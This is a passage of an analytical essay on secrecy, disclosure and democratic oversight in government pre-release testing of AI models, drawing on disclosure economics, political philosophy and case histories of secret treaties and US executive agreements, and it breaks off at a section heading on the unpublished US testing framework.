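An argument from economics implies that selective publication should not work. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who know the quality of their products and can either prove it or say nothing. They concluded that buyers will assume the worst about a silent seller, so nearly every seller will disclose.

Suppose no law requires five developers to publish their safety test scores, which are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, where 5 is safest. If all of them stay silent, customers can only assume that each scored the average, which is 3. The developers with 5 and 4 therefore gain by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes as well. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes, and everyone can work out that the remaining developer scored 1.

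Customers can infer a bad result from a developer's silence only if publishing is cheap, they can trust what is published, and they know the developer has a result. In AI testing, they often don't know this. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers can withhold bad news when investors are unsure whether they have any news. A company with a bad result then looks the same to outsiders as a company with no result.

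Selective publication can make AI models look much safer than they are. In a hypothetical example, evaluators test 100 models, 30 of which are bad. Developers publish 90 percent of the good results and 20 percent of the bad ones, so the public sees 63 good results and 6 bad ones. Someone who judged the industry by its published results would think about 9 percent of models were bad, when the true figure is 30 percent.

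Of the 31 tested models with no published result, 24 (77 percent) are bad. If outsiders knew which models evaluators had tested, they would treat a missing result as a serious warning. The example also includes 200 untested models, of which 60 (30 percent) are bad. If outsiders cannot tell these from the tested ones, they see 231 models with no published result, of which 84 (36 percent) are bad. That is only slightly above the 30 percent they would expect for any model they knew nothing about, so a developer loses almost nothing by hiding a bad result.

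| What an outsider knows about a model | Chance that it is bad |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 30% |
| The developer published its test result | 9% |
| Evaluators tested it and nobody published the result | 77% |
| Nobody published a result, and it may never have had a test | 36% |

Nobody knows the real percentages, and results are seldom simply good or bad. OpenAI's card for Astra, for example, reported an alarming finding but left out the comparison that would have made it more alarming. Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold results, such as when they concern a weakness that another company has not yet fixed. These reasons make silence weaker evidence of a bad result than the 77 percent figure suggests, but a company with a bad result can also use them as an excuse.

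The example does show how much outsiders could learn from the least sensitive of the six secrets, the fact that a test took place. If evaluators published a list of completed tests after each launch, without any results, the chance that a developer's silence hid a bad result would rise from 36 percent to 77 percent for the models listed. The developers of the 7 good models would then have a strong reason to publish their results. The British minister who would not name the companies that had given UK AISI early access withheld information that outsiders needed to interpret those companies' silence.

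## Democratic deficit and when secrecy creates one

A democratic deficit is a gap between the power a body exercises and the control that citizens or their representatives have over it. To measure one, we have to ask what the body can do to people and who can stop it, change its instructions or replace its leaders. The British minister refused to tell Parliament which companies were giving UK AISI early access to their models, but Parliament could still question him, cut his institute's budget or bring down his government.

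A body can operate openly and still have a large democratic deficit if citizens and their representatives cannot control it. An appointed panel that could ban any AI model would have such a deficit, even if it broadcast every meeting, if its members served for life and no court or legislature could overrule them. A body that never shows voters its results can have a small deficit if a legislature reads its files and votes each year on whether to renew it. Democratic control is broader than accountability in Bovens's sense because representatives also exercise it in advance, when they write a body's rules.

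The less power a body has, the smaller its democratic deficit can be. UK AISI cannot block a release, so its secrets matter less to democratic control than those of a regulator with that power. But informal power also counts. The White House merely asked two companies to keep their newest models from British testers, and Anthropic did not hand over Mythos 5.1.

Secrecy creates a deficit when it disables a control that people would otherwise have. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), names elections, public opinion and public debate as three such controls, all of which depend on information. He cites an American attorney general who said that warrantless surveillance had been "extremely helpful" against terrorism, but that he could not give examples because the programme was classified. Citizens could not check the claim, but they could not ignore it either, because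 they let governments keep secrets on the assumption that some information must stay hidden. An official who said that secret tests had shown a model to be safe would put them in the same position.

### Bentham and Kant against secret government

The English jurist Jeremy Bentham published part of a treatise on parliamentary procedure in 1791. In *On Publicity*, a chapter published later, he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and said that a regular government should not adopt it as its system. He thought that people with power face constant temptation and that public scrutiny is the best protection against it. He also argued that publicity would help voters choose well and let an assembly learn from people outside it.

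Bentham allowed exceptions to publicity, such as when it would help an enemy or needlessly hurt innocent people. He also defended the secret ballot, because an open vote could expose a voter to pressure from a landlord or employer whose interests conflicted with the public's. This suggests a reason to protect a junior analyst at a testing institute who fears a future employer, but not the institute itself.

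Immanuel Kant proposed a more general test in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this principle, other small states would unite against it or rival powers would compete for the territory. Kant took the plan's dependence on secrecy as a sign that it was wrong.

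The test can show that a principle is unjust but not that it is just, because, as Kant recognised, a state with overwhelming power has no need to hide its intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) concludes that, if Kant's examples are a guide, the stronger a despot is, the more principles he can safely announce.

The standard counterexample to Kant's publicity test is a legitimate plan that would fail if announced. If the police publish the date of a raid on a mafia gang, the gang will hide, but that does not make the raid unjust. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the date of a currency devaluation as another example. A defender of Kant can reply that the test applies to the principle behind a plan, not to its details. The police can openly say that they sometimes raid criminals without warning, and the raids will still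 work.

This reply preserves the test but makes it easier to pass, because almost any secret looks acceptable if officials describe it generally enough. Kant did not say how specific the principle had to be, and "We withhold information when releasing it would do harm" could cover both a list of undercover officers and a minister's embarrassing mistake. The philosopher David Luban suggested asking why publicity would defeat the plan. That defeat counts against the plan only if the people who would frustrate it have, at least in part, morally good grounds for doing so.

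Luban's version distinguishes two reasons for secrecy in AI testing. An institute can announce that it hides test questions so that developers cannot train models on them, and the policy will work just as well. But suppose its real principle is to keep quiet about failed safeguards so that developers will keep giving it access to their models. If it announced this, customers would stop treating its silence as reassuring, and legislators might force it to publish. Both responses would be justified, so the principle fails.

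### A public decision to keep a secret

A principle passes Kant's test if officials could defend it in public. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wanted them to actually defend it. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), he noted that democracy requires openness, but some democratically chosen policies will not work without secrecy. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) describes his answer as "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The secret itself is the first order, and the decision to keep that kind of secret is the second. For example, a town council can publicly debate whether the police may use unmarked cars, and later reverse its decision, without publishing the number plates.

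Thompson had already set out more detailed conditions with Amy Gutmann in their 1996 book *Democracy and Disagreement*, which Sagar quotes. Under these conditions, officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and they may not hide that they are withholding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details after officials have carried it out.

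Freedom-of-information laws partly meet these conditions, because legislatures debate the exemptions in public and can amend them. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* develops this point into a defence of secrecy. If people disagree about what information citizens are entitled to, a democratic legislature has to decide, and its decision also determines what the state may withhold. But a legislature that approves an exemption for commercial information has not approved every official's decision about what counts as commercial, so somebody still has to review those decisions.

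Mokrosinska (2018) explains in *Why states have no right to privacy* why the state owes citizens this review. Private information is nobody else's business, but people can still legitimately demand oversight of secret information. She argues that governments cannot claim privacy against the citizens they are accountable to, but that democratic authority may include a right to keep secrets. A developer may have a claim to privacy for its unreleased designs, but a government institute that tests the model cannot use that claim to shield its own conduct from scrutiny.

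Officials sometimes justify secrecy by necessity alone, without a public decision. Blog of the APA (2026) describes the position that accountability normally comes first but gives way when a threat to national security is serious enough, and questions whether this makes the secrecy legitimate. The officials who want the secrecy are often the only people who know how serious the threat is. Under Thompson's criterion, they at least have to defend the general rule before an emergency.

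### Overseers who know only what they are told

Thompson's criterion depends on review, and reviewers need information. *Secrets and Leaks* (Sagar 2013) objects that the lawmakers and judges who oversee national security lack both the relevant information and the ability to judge what harm its release would do. The executive has both, so an official with something to hide can decide what the overseers see.

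Sagar's earlier article gives examples. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned about the president's warrantless wiretapping from the press. One of them, Ron Wyden, complained: "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." American courts can review classified documents in freedom-of-information cases, but they have usually deferred to officials' predictions of harm. Over half a century, the government repeatedly refused requests for even the most general intelligence budget figures, citing national security. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that releasing a single total would immediately prompt questions about what it included. Sagar argued that citizens who demand a justification for a secret will get only generalities if the justification is itself sensitive.

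He argues that better access for overseers would not fully solve the problem. A secret committee has to stop individual members from publishing what they learn, so it will probably decide by majority vote. A majority from the president's party may protect him, while one from the other party may use secrets to damage him, and outsiders cannot tell whether either is happening.

Sagar also considered an independent panel to settle disputes over secrets, but gave three reasons to doubt the idea in a short piece about the book, *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (2013). First, outsiders may not know enough about politics to tell a cover-up from delicate diplomacy. Second, they have no neutral way to weigh public participation against security. Third, politicians will try to capture the panel because its decisions matter, and citizens who cannot read its reasoning will not know whether the politicians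 have succeeded. He thought the criticism of the secret American surveillance court after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures supported this argument.

Later disclosure has its own weakness, which is that it depends on the government to release the secret. Bentham argued that the harm from publishing a secret eventually ends while the benefit does not, though he admitted that defence and foreign relations hardly allow a time limit. Sagar replied that someone in government still has to decide when the harm has ended, and a later administration may have its own reasons to wait. For example, President George W. Bush issued an order letting a sitting president withhold his predecessors' papers shortly before Ronald Reagan's were due for release, and Reagan's were expected to cover a scandal involving Bush's father.

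That leaves leaks, which Sagar thought democracies rely on in practice. The executive does not control them, but a government cannot authorise its own staff to break its rules, and readers cannot check an anonymous source's motives. In AI testing, leaks revealed both the White House request about British testers and the suppressed NIST report. Those leaks depended on particular people choosing to talk, so they offer little assurance about the secrets that nobody leaked.

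Sagar's objection was about intelligence. His article excluded domestic policy, where he thought an independent regulator was more suitable because people have enough information to judge whether it is impartial. AI testing falls somewhere between the two. Once a model is on sale, university researchers can run their own tests and compare the results with the government's, which nobody can do with an intelligence report. Before release, though, the dependence is worse than Sagar described, because legislators rely on the institute, which in turn relies on the developer for the right version of the model and enough time to test it. An institute that received a weakened version could unknowingly mislead a committee.

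### Can expert bodies do without open contest?

A testing institute is also a body of unelected experts, and political scientists have long argued about whether such bodies are undemocratic. In the best-known dispute, about the European Union, Andrew Moravcsik argued in "In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'" (2002) that indirect controls can be enough. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in "Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU" (2006) that they are not enough without open competition between rival leaders and policies.

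Moravcsik pointed out that the EU has a small budget and few officials, and cannot do much without broad agreement. Voters can remove the national governments that control many of its decisions, and they directly elect the European Parliament, which controls others. The EU also does much work that democracies give to unelected specialists at home, such as running a central bank. Since most voters care little about these subjects, he doubted that more participation would produce an informed debate.

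His argument about limited power applies well to UK AISI, which has less formal power than the EU and answers to a minister who answers to Parliament. His comparison with specialist bodies applies only to part of the work. Measuring how often a model completes a cyberattack is a technical task, but deciding what rate is too high requires a judgement about what risks the public should bear, which expertise alone cannot settle. The claim that voters do not care is also harder to make when members of Congress are asking why CAISI's safety reports no longer appear.

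Another of Moravcsik's premises does not apply to a closed institute at all. He thought EU lawmaking was fairly transparent, partly because so many governments and officials took part that it was hard to do anything quietly. Anyone who uses his argument to defend secret testing has to identify some other way for outsiders to find out what the testers are doing.

Follesdal and Hix accepted that some institutions should be insulated from elections. But they argued that voters work out what they want partly by hearing rivals defend different policies, so experts cannot just look up the public's preferences and carry them out. Even a policy that happens to match those preferences is not democratic if nothing makes it continue to match them. A kind dictator might give people what they want, but they could not make him continue.

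Both points apply to the threshold for delaying a model. One party might accept a higher risk of cyberattacks in return for faster medical research, and another might not. Voters cannot choose between them if neither party knows the current threshold. Follesdal and Hix also stressed that EU policies create winners and losers. A decision about which organisations get early access to a model that finds software flaws does the same, but a correctly measured score leaves no one worse off.

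Follesdal and Hix's complaint that the EU lacks a proper opposition applies less to a national AI institute. Britain and the United States already have opposition parties that can attack the government's AI policy and offer another. But to do so, the parties need to know the policy and enough of the test results to argue that it is failing. For AI testing, Moravcsik makes a reasonable case for leaving the measurements to specialists, but Follesdal and Hix's case for political competition is stronger when it comes to setting the thresholds.

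### Four ways to run a secret testing programme

Thompson's criterion can be applied to four hypothetical programmes. In each, a government institute tests models before release and can delay a launch for three months.

In the first case, the rules are public but the results are secret. Parliament debates the threshold, publishes it, and votes to keep each model's score secret. This can meet Thompson's criterion, provided that the law also says who may review the scores and when the secrecy ends. Opposition parties can argue for a stricter threshold, but the public cannot tell whether the institute applies the threshold honestly. If a model scores 45 against a limit of 30 and launches anyway, only someone with access to the score will notice.

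The second has secret rules and public results. It could also meet the criterion if Parliament openly decided that the threshold had to stay secret and a committee could revisit that decision. Citizens would learn a lot about models but little about how the government uses its power over those models. A developer whose launch was delayed could not tell whether the institute had treated its competitors the same way.

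The threshold would not stay secret for long if the institute also announced its decisions. Suppose it clears models with scores of 12, 25 and 38 and delays those with 44 and 61. If it uses a single threshold, anyone can work out that the threshold lies between 38 and 44. To protect the threshold, the government would then have to publish less about its decisions, which would weaken public control further.

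In the third programme, both the rules and the results are secret, but a legislative committee sees them. Thompson's criterion does not rule this out, because Parliament could set up the committee by a public vote, explain why it needs to work in private, and reconsider the arrangement every few years. Sagar's objection matters most here. The committee may see only the files the institute selects, and voters cannot tell a vigilant committee from a docile one. The programme is legitimate only if the committee can demand documents and question the testers itself, and if its members can tell the public when the institute refuses. Even then, voters have much less to argue about than under the first programme.

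In the fourth, both are secret, so outsiders know nothing. If the programme's existence is also hidden, it fails because nobody has publicly decided to allow it. It still fails if Parliament passed a law letting the institute test models in complete secrecy. The law would satisfy the demand for a public decision, but nobody could later review how the institute had used its power. Even if the institute were making excellent decisions, like the kind dictator, citizens would have no way to make sure it continued to do so.

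Only the fourth programme therefore fails the criterion outright. How well the other three meet it depends on details of review that Thompson's phrase does not specify. Follesdal and Hix would rank the programmes more clearly, and would have reason to prefer the first because it is the only one in which rival parties can openly contest the threshold from the start.

### When the government itself uses AI in secret

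Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, examined a related problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. National security agencies already work inside one black box because they classify much of what they do. When they use AI to help choose targets or identify threats, they add a second, because even the system's operators may be unable to explain its output. Deeks argued that this makes it harder for Congress, the courts and the public to check that officials act lawfully and competently and can justify what they do. It also weakens checks inside the government, since an agency's lawyers may not understand the system they have to approve.

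Sagar worried that officials would not tell overseers what they knew. Deeks's argument adds another difficulty, because officials using the systems she describes could tell overseers everything they know and still be unable to say why the software picked out a particular person.

Pre-deployment testing differs from the use of a classified targeting system because its purpose is to make an AI model at least a little less opaque. A test produces evidence about how the model behaves, which an institute can give to a committee even if nobody can explain the behaviour. The model also usually goes on sale afterwards, so outsiders can check some of the findings, whereas they never get to try the targeting system. And a testing institute does not itself use the model's output to act against anyone.

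The two problems occur together when the tester is a national security agency, or when the government tests a model that it also wants to use. Officials might learn about a dangerous ability before the public does, and have a reason to keep it secret because it is useful to them. A legislator who saw only the test report would know what the model could do, but would still need to ask how the government planned to use it.

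## Secret treaties and executive agreements

People who object to "secret treaties" may have any of three practices in mind. Governments may negotiate in private but publish the text before it takes effect, which leaves time to reject the deal. They may keep the text itself secret while it binds them. Or they may publish an agreement that took effect without any legislature reviewing it.

### Wartime promises and Wilson's answer

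In the Treaty of London, signed on 26 April 1915, Britain, France and Russia promised Italy enemy territory if it joined the war on their side within a month. The treaty required the parties to keep it secret. Italian deputies voted to give their government war powers on 20 May without having seen the treaty, and Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary three days later. In 1916 the British and French governments secretly agreed how to divide much of the Ottoman Empire between them. The public could read these agreements only in late 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia and published the texts from the foreign ministry's files.

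In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Although the phrase literally covered negotiations too, he soon explained that he had meant to rule out only secret agreements, not private discussion of delicate matters. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, he and the leaders of Britain, France and Italy settled the main terms in private, while reporters could attend only the formal sessions. The resulting Treaty of Versailles was public when the US Senate voted on it, and the Senate rejected it twice. Many senators objected to its promise to protect other members of the new League of Nations against attack.

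The League of Nations' covenant said that no treaty would bind its members until they had registered it for publication. Article 102 of the UN Charter (1945) also requires members to register their treaties, but an unregistered treaty still binds them. They just cannot rely on it before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. If one party breaches the treaty, the other can still retaliate or, if both have agreed, go to a tribunal outside the UN. Governments that want to hide a deal seldom plan to sue each other in a UN court, so they lose little by not registering it.

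Secret treaties survived both rules. Donaldson (2017), in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, used public debates and foreign ministry archives to trace how and why they persisted, even in liberal democracies. Her history challenges the assumption that governments have steadily become more open and complicates the link that reformers drew between publishing treaties and respecting the law. If secrecy makes breaking the law easier, we would expect governments to often use secret agreements to hide violations of their existing commitments. *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson* observes that they do not seem to, and offers her account of foreign ministry lawyers' influence as one possible explanation. But those lawyers work for the government that wants secrecy, and outsiders cannot check whether it took their advice.

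### ACTA and the vote at the end

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, or ACTA, was meant to strengthen enforcement against counterfeit goods and online copyright infringement. The United States, Japan, the EU and eight other countries began formal talks in June 2008 and kept their drafts confidential. In 2009 the US trade office refused a FOIA request for drafts on national security grounds.

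The drafts leaked anyway. Under one early proposal, internet companies might have had to disconnect customers who repeatedly infringed copyright. In March 2010 a full draft appeared online, showing which country wanted what. The European Parliament voted by 633 to 13 that month to demand more openness. In April the negotiators published a draft themselves, with the countries' names removed. The final text, finished before the end of the year, did not require companies to disconnect customers.

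The EU and 22 of its member states signed ACTA in January 2012. Kader Arif, the member of the European Parliament responsible for examining it, resigned from that role in protest at how the governments had handled it. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated across Europe in February. On 4 July the Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, so the EU could not join. Too few other countries ratified it for it to take effect.

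ACTA's negotiators reached agreement within months of the full draft leaking, so disclosure did not stop them from bargaining. The deal failed later, when legislators voted on the finished text. Secrecy may have contributed to that failure, because people who had learned about the worst proposals from leaks had little reason to believe officials who said those proposals were gone. It is unclear from this case whether earlier openness would have saved the agreement or ended the talks sooner, or how many legislators opposed the text itself and how many opposed the way governments had produced it.

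### TTIP and the published proposals

The EU was more open in its next big trade negotiation, over the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) with the United States. Talks began in July 2013 under a classified negotiating mandate from EU governments to the European Commission. The mandate soon leaked, and the governments declassified it in October 2014. In January 2015 the Commission began publishing its own proposals for the text. It did not publish American proposals or the combined drafts showing both sides' positions.

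Legislators could read the combined drafts in secure reading rooms. When German members of parliament gained access in early 2016, they had to leave their phones outside, could stay for about two hours at a time, and could not repeat what they had read. This meant that a member who did not understand a clause on food safety could not show it to a food scientist. In May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the drafts, including American positions. The negotiators held two more formal rounds, then stopped after Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. In 2019 the EU governments declared the mandate obsolete.

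The Americans learned nothing new when the EU published its proposals, because the EU had already given them the same documents. The Commission did not reveal the lowest offer it would accept. The EU's negotiating mandate was closer to a real bargaining secret, but without a final agreement we can't judge whether revealing it led to worse terms for the EU.

Openness could also have left negotiators less room to compromise, as Putnam thought it did over the Panama Canal. Campaigners collected more than three million signatures against TTIP and a similar agreement with Canada. But the EU and the United States also disagreed about substance, including government purchasing and special courts for investors, and the change of American president would have been a serious obstacle in any case. Negotiators had mostly completed the Canadian agreement before the Commission changed its policy. It faced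 many of the same protesters, and the European Parliament approved it in 2017. The two deals differed in too many ways to conclude from this that secrecy helped the Canadian one.

### A legal opinion that took five years to obtain

European law gives outsiders some power to challenge secrecy in negotiations. In July 2009 Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked to see a legal opinion about planned talks with the United States, written by lawyers for the Council, which represents EU governments. According to the EU General Court, the talks were about making financial data available to the US Treasury to trace payments to terrorists. The opinion covered the powers under which the EU could make the agreement.

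The Council refused to release the whole opinion, arguing that disclosure would harm the negotiations. In 't Veld won part of her case in 2012. The Council appealed and lost entirely (Peers, 2014). In *Council v In 't Veld* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that an institution must explain how releasing a document would specifically and actually harm international relations. Fear of revealing a disagreement about the EU's legal powers was not enough. The Council could still withhold passages about the content and aims of the negotiations.

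The ruling mattered beyond this one opinion. Access Info Europe (2014), a campaign group, obtained a leaked Council document acknowledging that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to demonstrate such harm. Wolters Kluwer's *The TTIP-gate* linked the judgment to complaints about secrecy in the trade talks under way at the time. But the judgment came almost five years after In 't Veld's request, and the EU had already concluded the agreement with the United States in 2010.

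In *Official secrets and the negotiation of international agreements* (2013), the EU law scholar Deirdre Curtin described control over access to official information as an executive power in its own right, less visible than other powers but no less important. EU institutions built up much of this power through internal security rules, and Curtin asked whether these rules had freed the executive from effective control by Parliament.

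Statewatch's earlier analysis, *Secret Europe*, reports that the European Parliament had considerable difficulty getting classified documents in time, even though new treaty provisions had given it a say over agreements that governments used to negotiate entirely among themselves. The executive institutions said that strict secrecy protected their negotiating strategies. National parliaments could not make up for this when the EU alone had the power to make the agreement. The European Parliament could reject a deal, but like the overseers Sagar described, it depended on the executive for information. *In 't Veld* shows that courts can limit this dependence, though too slowly to help legislators during a negotiation.

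### American agreements that bypass the Senate

The European Parliament at least voted on ACTA, whereas the US government planned to join it by executive agreement, without a vote in Congress. The Constitution's only procedure for making treaties requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and presidents now seldom use it. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) reports that Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, Barack Obama about five a year, and Donald Trump only five in his first three and a half years. Since the late 1930s, well over 90 percent of US international agreements have been executive agreements, which are as binding as treaties under international law.

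In most cases Congress has authorised the agreement in advance, through a statute that may give little detail about what the agreement should contain. The president can then negotiate and conclude it before Congress or the public knows it exists. For example, in a 2020 article on the legal website Just Security, Hathaway and her co-authors described an important agreement with Sudan that the government did not have to show to Congress until it was already binding. The government then had another 180 days to publish it.

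Congress tried to keep track of executive agreements through the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, or Case Act, which required the State Department to send it nearly all of them within 60 days of their taking effect. Other rules required the department to publish the more important ones.

Hathaway and colleagues sued the department under FOIA to find out whether it complied. They obtained 5,689 of the one-page memos, covering January 1989 to January 2017, that the department attaches to unclassified agreements when it reports them to Congress. They then looked for each agreement in the public and commercial collections.

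The State Department's main public database contained only 31 percent of the agreements in the memos. A commercial database contained 83 percent, largely because a law librarian, Igor Kavass, had spent years tracking down texts that the government had not published. State Department lawyers told the researchers that they considered the commercial database more reliable than their own. For 605 of the memos, the researchers could not find the agreement in any collection. The department could have published more, since a website it ran between 2006 and early 2013 carried about 88 percent of the agreements reported in those years.

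The number of agreements Congress never received was harder to measure. The commercial database had the text of 2,027 agreements for which the department had produced no memo, but the Case Act did not cover all of them. In a random sample of 92, the researchers found that 20 percent were treaties the Senate had approved, 9 percent were not legally binding, and 2 percent only carried out other agreements. Perhaps another 20 percent were too minor for the Act to cover. The researchers concluded that the department should have reported well over 1,000 of the agreements and apparently had not.

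However, a missing memo does not prove that Congress never saw the agreement. One of the missing memos was for a 2014 agreement that allowed nearly 10,000 American troops to stay in Afghanistan, and a government lawyer later said that the department had misfiled the memo. Either the department had failed to report many agreements, or it was wrong when it told a court that it had handed over all its memos.

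The State Department also reported agreements late. By its own notes, it missed the deadline for about 40 percent of those on its 2006–2013 website. Former officials blamed a shortage of lawyers and poor record-keeping rather than a wish to hide anything. Congress made little use of the reports it did receive. Former committee staff who had handled them said they had no time to read them carefully, and none had checked whether the law cited in a memo authorised the agreement. Some memos cited the whole Foreign Assistance Act, which runs to 285 pages. Congress had the legal power to question and punish the executive, but it rarely acted as the forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

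### Promises that are not legally binding

Executive agreements had to go to Congress eventually. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) studies nonbinding agreements, which the executive branch did not have to report or publish until September 2023. These agreements create no obligations under international law, but governments often keep them anyway because they want the other side to do the same and care about their own reputations. The executive branch claims it can make them on practically any subject without asking Congress.

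Nobody had a complete list of America's nonbinding international agreements when Bradley and colleagues built two databases of more than 3,000 of them, partly by sending FOIA requests to over 20 federal agencies. Many of the most important American deals of recent decades have taken this form, including the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why that deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". His answer explains why presidents want an alternative to treaties, but a vote is most effective as a control on a president who expects to lose it.

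Governments already use nonbinding agreements for AI testing. In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding to work together on developing tests for advanced AI models. They announced it publicly, but neither legislature had to approve it.

### The reform of December 2022

Congress amended the Case Act in December 2022, adopting several changes that Hathaway and colleagues had proposed, according to Just Security's *Congress Mandates Sweeping Transparency Reforms for International Agreements*. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report to Congress every month, sending the text of each agreement once officials have signed or finalised it and reporting again when the agreement takes effect. The department must also identify the legal authority for each agreement and publish most texts within 120 days after the agreements take effect.

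The Act also covers some nonbinding agreements for the first time. The State Department must report those that could significantly affect American foreign policy, and any that a leader of either party on the House or Senate foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes how the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power in April 2025. The senator asked for the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed, and the department included those terms in its report the following month.

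The reform makes a large exception for nonbinding agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* notes that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to the researchers' lawsuit. A nonbinding agreement between the American and British militaries to test AI models together could fall under the same exception.

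The first results were mixed. After six months, Just Security's *Transparency of International Agreements Under the Revised Case-Zablocki Act* found substantially more openness but raised questions about compliance. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an official audit, covered the 18 months to March 2025. The State Department had reported 311 agreements to Congress, 90 of them late. One agreement concluded in early November 2024 reached Congress at the end of March 2025. About a quarter of the agreements were exempt from publication. The department had published about 86 percent of the rest, but only 53 percent on time.

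The late rate of 29 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 40 percent because the deadlines had changed. Neither figure counts agreements that officials never reported. GAO found that the State Department did not ask other agencies to confirm that they had handed over everything, and had no proper way for its own staff to report violations. The department gave Congress the same standard paragraph about the president's constitutional powers for every nonbinding agreement.

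Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, pointed out that the State Department had done better with the 88 nonbinding agreements than with the binding ones. Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, also argued that its compliance had worsened since the audit period ended. Some of his evidence comes from one side of a legal dispute, because he relied partly on a lawsuit by Lawfare, which published his article. He thought the delays had persisted for so long because officials make their careers by negotiating agreements, while reporting them to Congress is a thankless administrative task.

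### When a secret agreement may be worth having

Some agreements might be impossible without secrecy, and a few of these may be good. In *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, Deeks (2017), who published a book on secret government uses of AI eight years later, argued that most of the secret commitments that had come to light were consistent with the UN Charter, and that some had advanced its purposes. She accepted, as a review in the online law journal Jotwell notes, that secret agreements had done much to undermine international stability, but thought people should not always treat them with suspicion.

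Deeks gave the example of Qatar, which secretly agreed with its Gulf neighbours in 2013 and 2014 to limit its help to groups hostile to them. Qatar might have refused to make this promise in public, because doing so could have looked like an admission. She also cited a secret agreement between Russia and the United States in July 2017 to keep Iranian-backed fighters out of certain parts of Syria.

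The best-known case is probably the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. The assurance helped end the crisis, and secrecy made the settlement easier because an open offer could have angered America's allies. But for years, Americans who did not know about the assurance could believe that Kennedy had won by refusing to compromise, a misleading lesson about how to handle the next crisis.

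Deeks could study only agreements that had become public, and this could bias her conclusion in either direction. Insiders may be more likely to leak an illegal agreement than a harmless one, in which case the hidden agreements are less likely to be illegal than the known ones. But officials may guard their worst agreements most carefully. Still, her evidence counts against the view that governments mostly use secrecy to break international law.

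A secret commitment that respects the UN Charter can still lack democratic consent, because a government can lawfully promise something that its legislature would have refused to support. Deeks recognised this problem and proposed procedures for states to reduce the harm to democracy from secret commitments. Under Thompson's criterion, for example, a legislature could debate in public which kinds of agreement officials may keep secret, for how long, and which legislators must see them.

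### What a legislature can do with a finished text

A legislature whose consent is necessary can reject an agreement, and rejection sometimes leads to a better one. In November 2009 EU governments signed an interim version of the financial data agreement that had prompted In 't Veld's request. The European Parliament rejected it the following February. Negotiators returned with a version that required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request for data, and the Parliament approved it in July. Its members had not taken part in the first negotiation, but their vote changed the result of the second. The Americans negotiated again because they still wanted the data. Negotiators did not offer a better version of ACTA after the Parliament rejected it two years later.

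The British Parliament has a weaker power. The government must normally give Parliament 21 sitting days to consider a treaty before ratifying it. The House of Commons can repeatedly delay ratification by voting against the treaty, but the government does not have to give it time to vote. This procedure does not cover nonbinding agreements.

Because the 2022 reform gives Congress the texts of many executive agreements before they take effect, Congress can still pass a law to restrict an agreement or stop the United States from joining it, even if the agreement does not need its approval. But the president can veto that law, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A president therefore needs the support of just over a third of either chamber to protect an executive agreement from such a law, compared with two-thirds of the senators present to get a treaty approved, or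 67 votes if all 100 are there.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could regain some control in advance by narrowing the statutes on which presidents rely, stating that a particular statute does not authorise international agreements, or making entry into certain agreements conditional on its approval. These changes would affect future agreements more than those already in force. Congress can also withhold funding. Hollis recounts that in 1988–1989 and 2005–2007 it denied funds to carry out agreements that the State Department had reported late. Control over spending also gives Congress some influence over nonbinding agreements, since a joint testing programme needs money for staff and computers even if no treaty requires it.

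All of these powers are easier to use if legislators know about agreements in advance. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the amended Case Act only a starting point, and said that notifying Congress does not replace consulting it. Some deals may never be written down. The Case Act requires officials to put oral international agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service found no similar explicit requirement for nonbinding ones. If American and British officials agreed by telephone which AI models British testers could see, Congress might have no document to examine. The White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their newest models from UK AISI was even further outside the Act's scope, because it went to American companies, not a foreign government.

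## The unpublished US framework for testing AI models

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from British testers, is one of the bodies responsible for a US scheme for reviewing models before release. The White House finished the scheme's main rules, which are seven pages long, by the start of August 2026 and discussed them with some AI companies, but it has not published them. In October the government refused to release any part of them to a non-profit that had sued for the text.

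### From published assessments to a classified threshold

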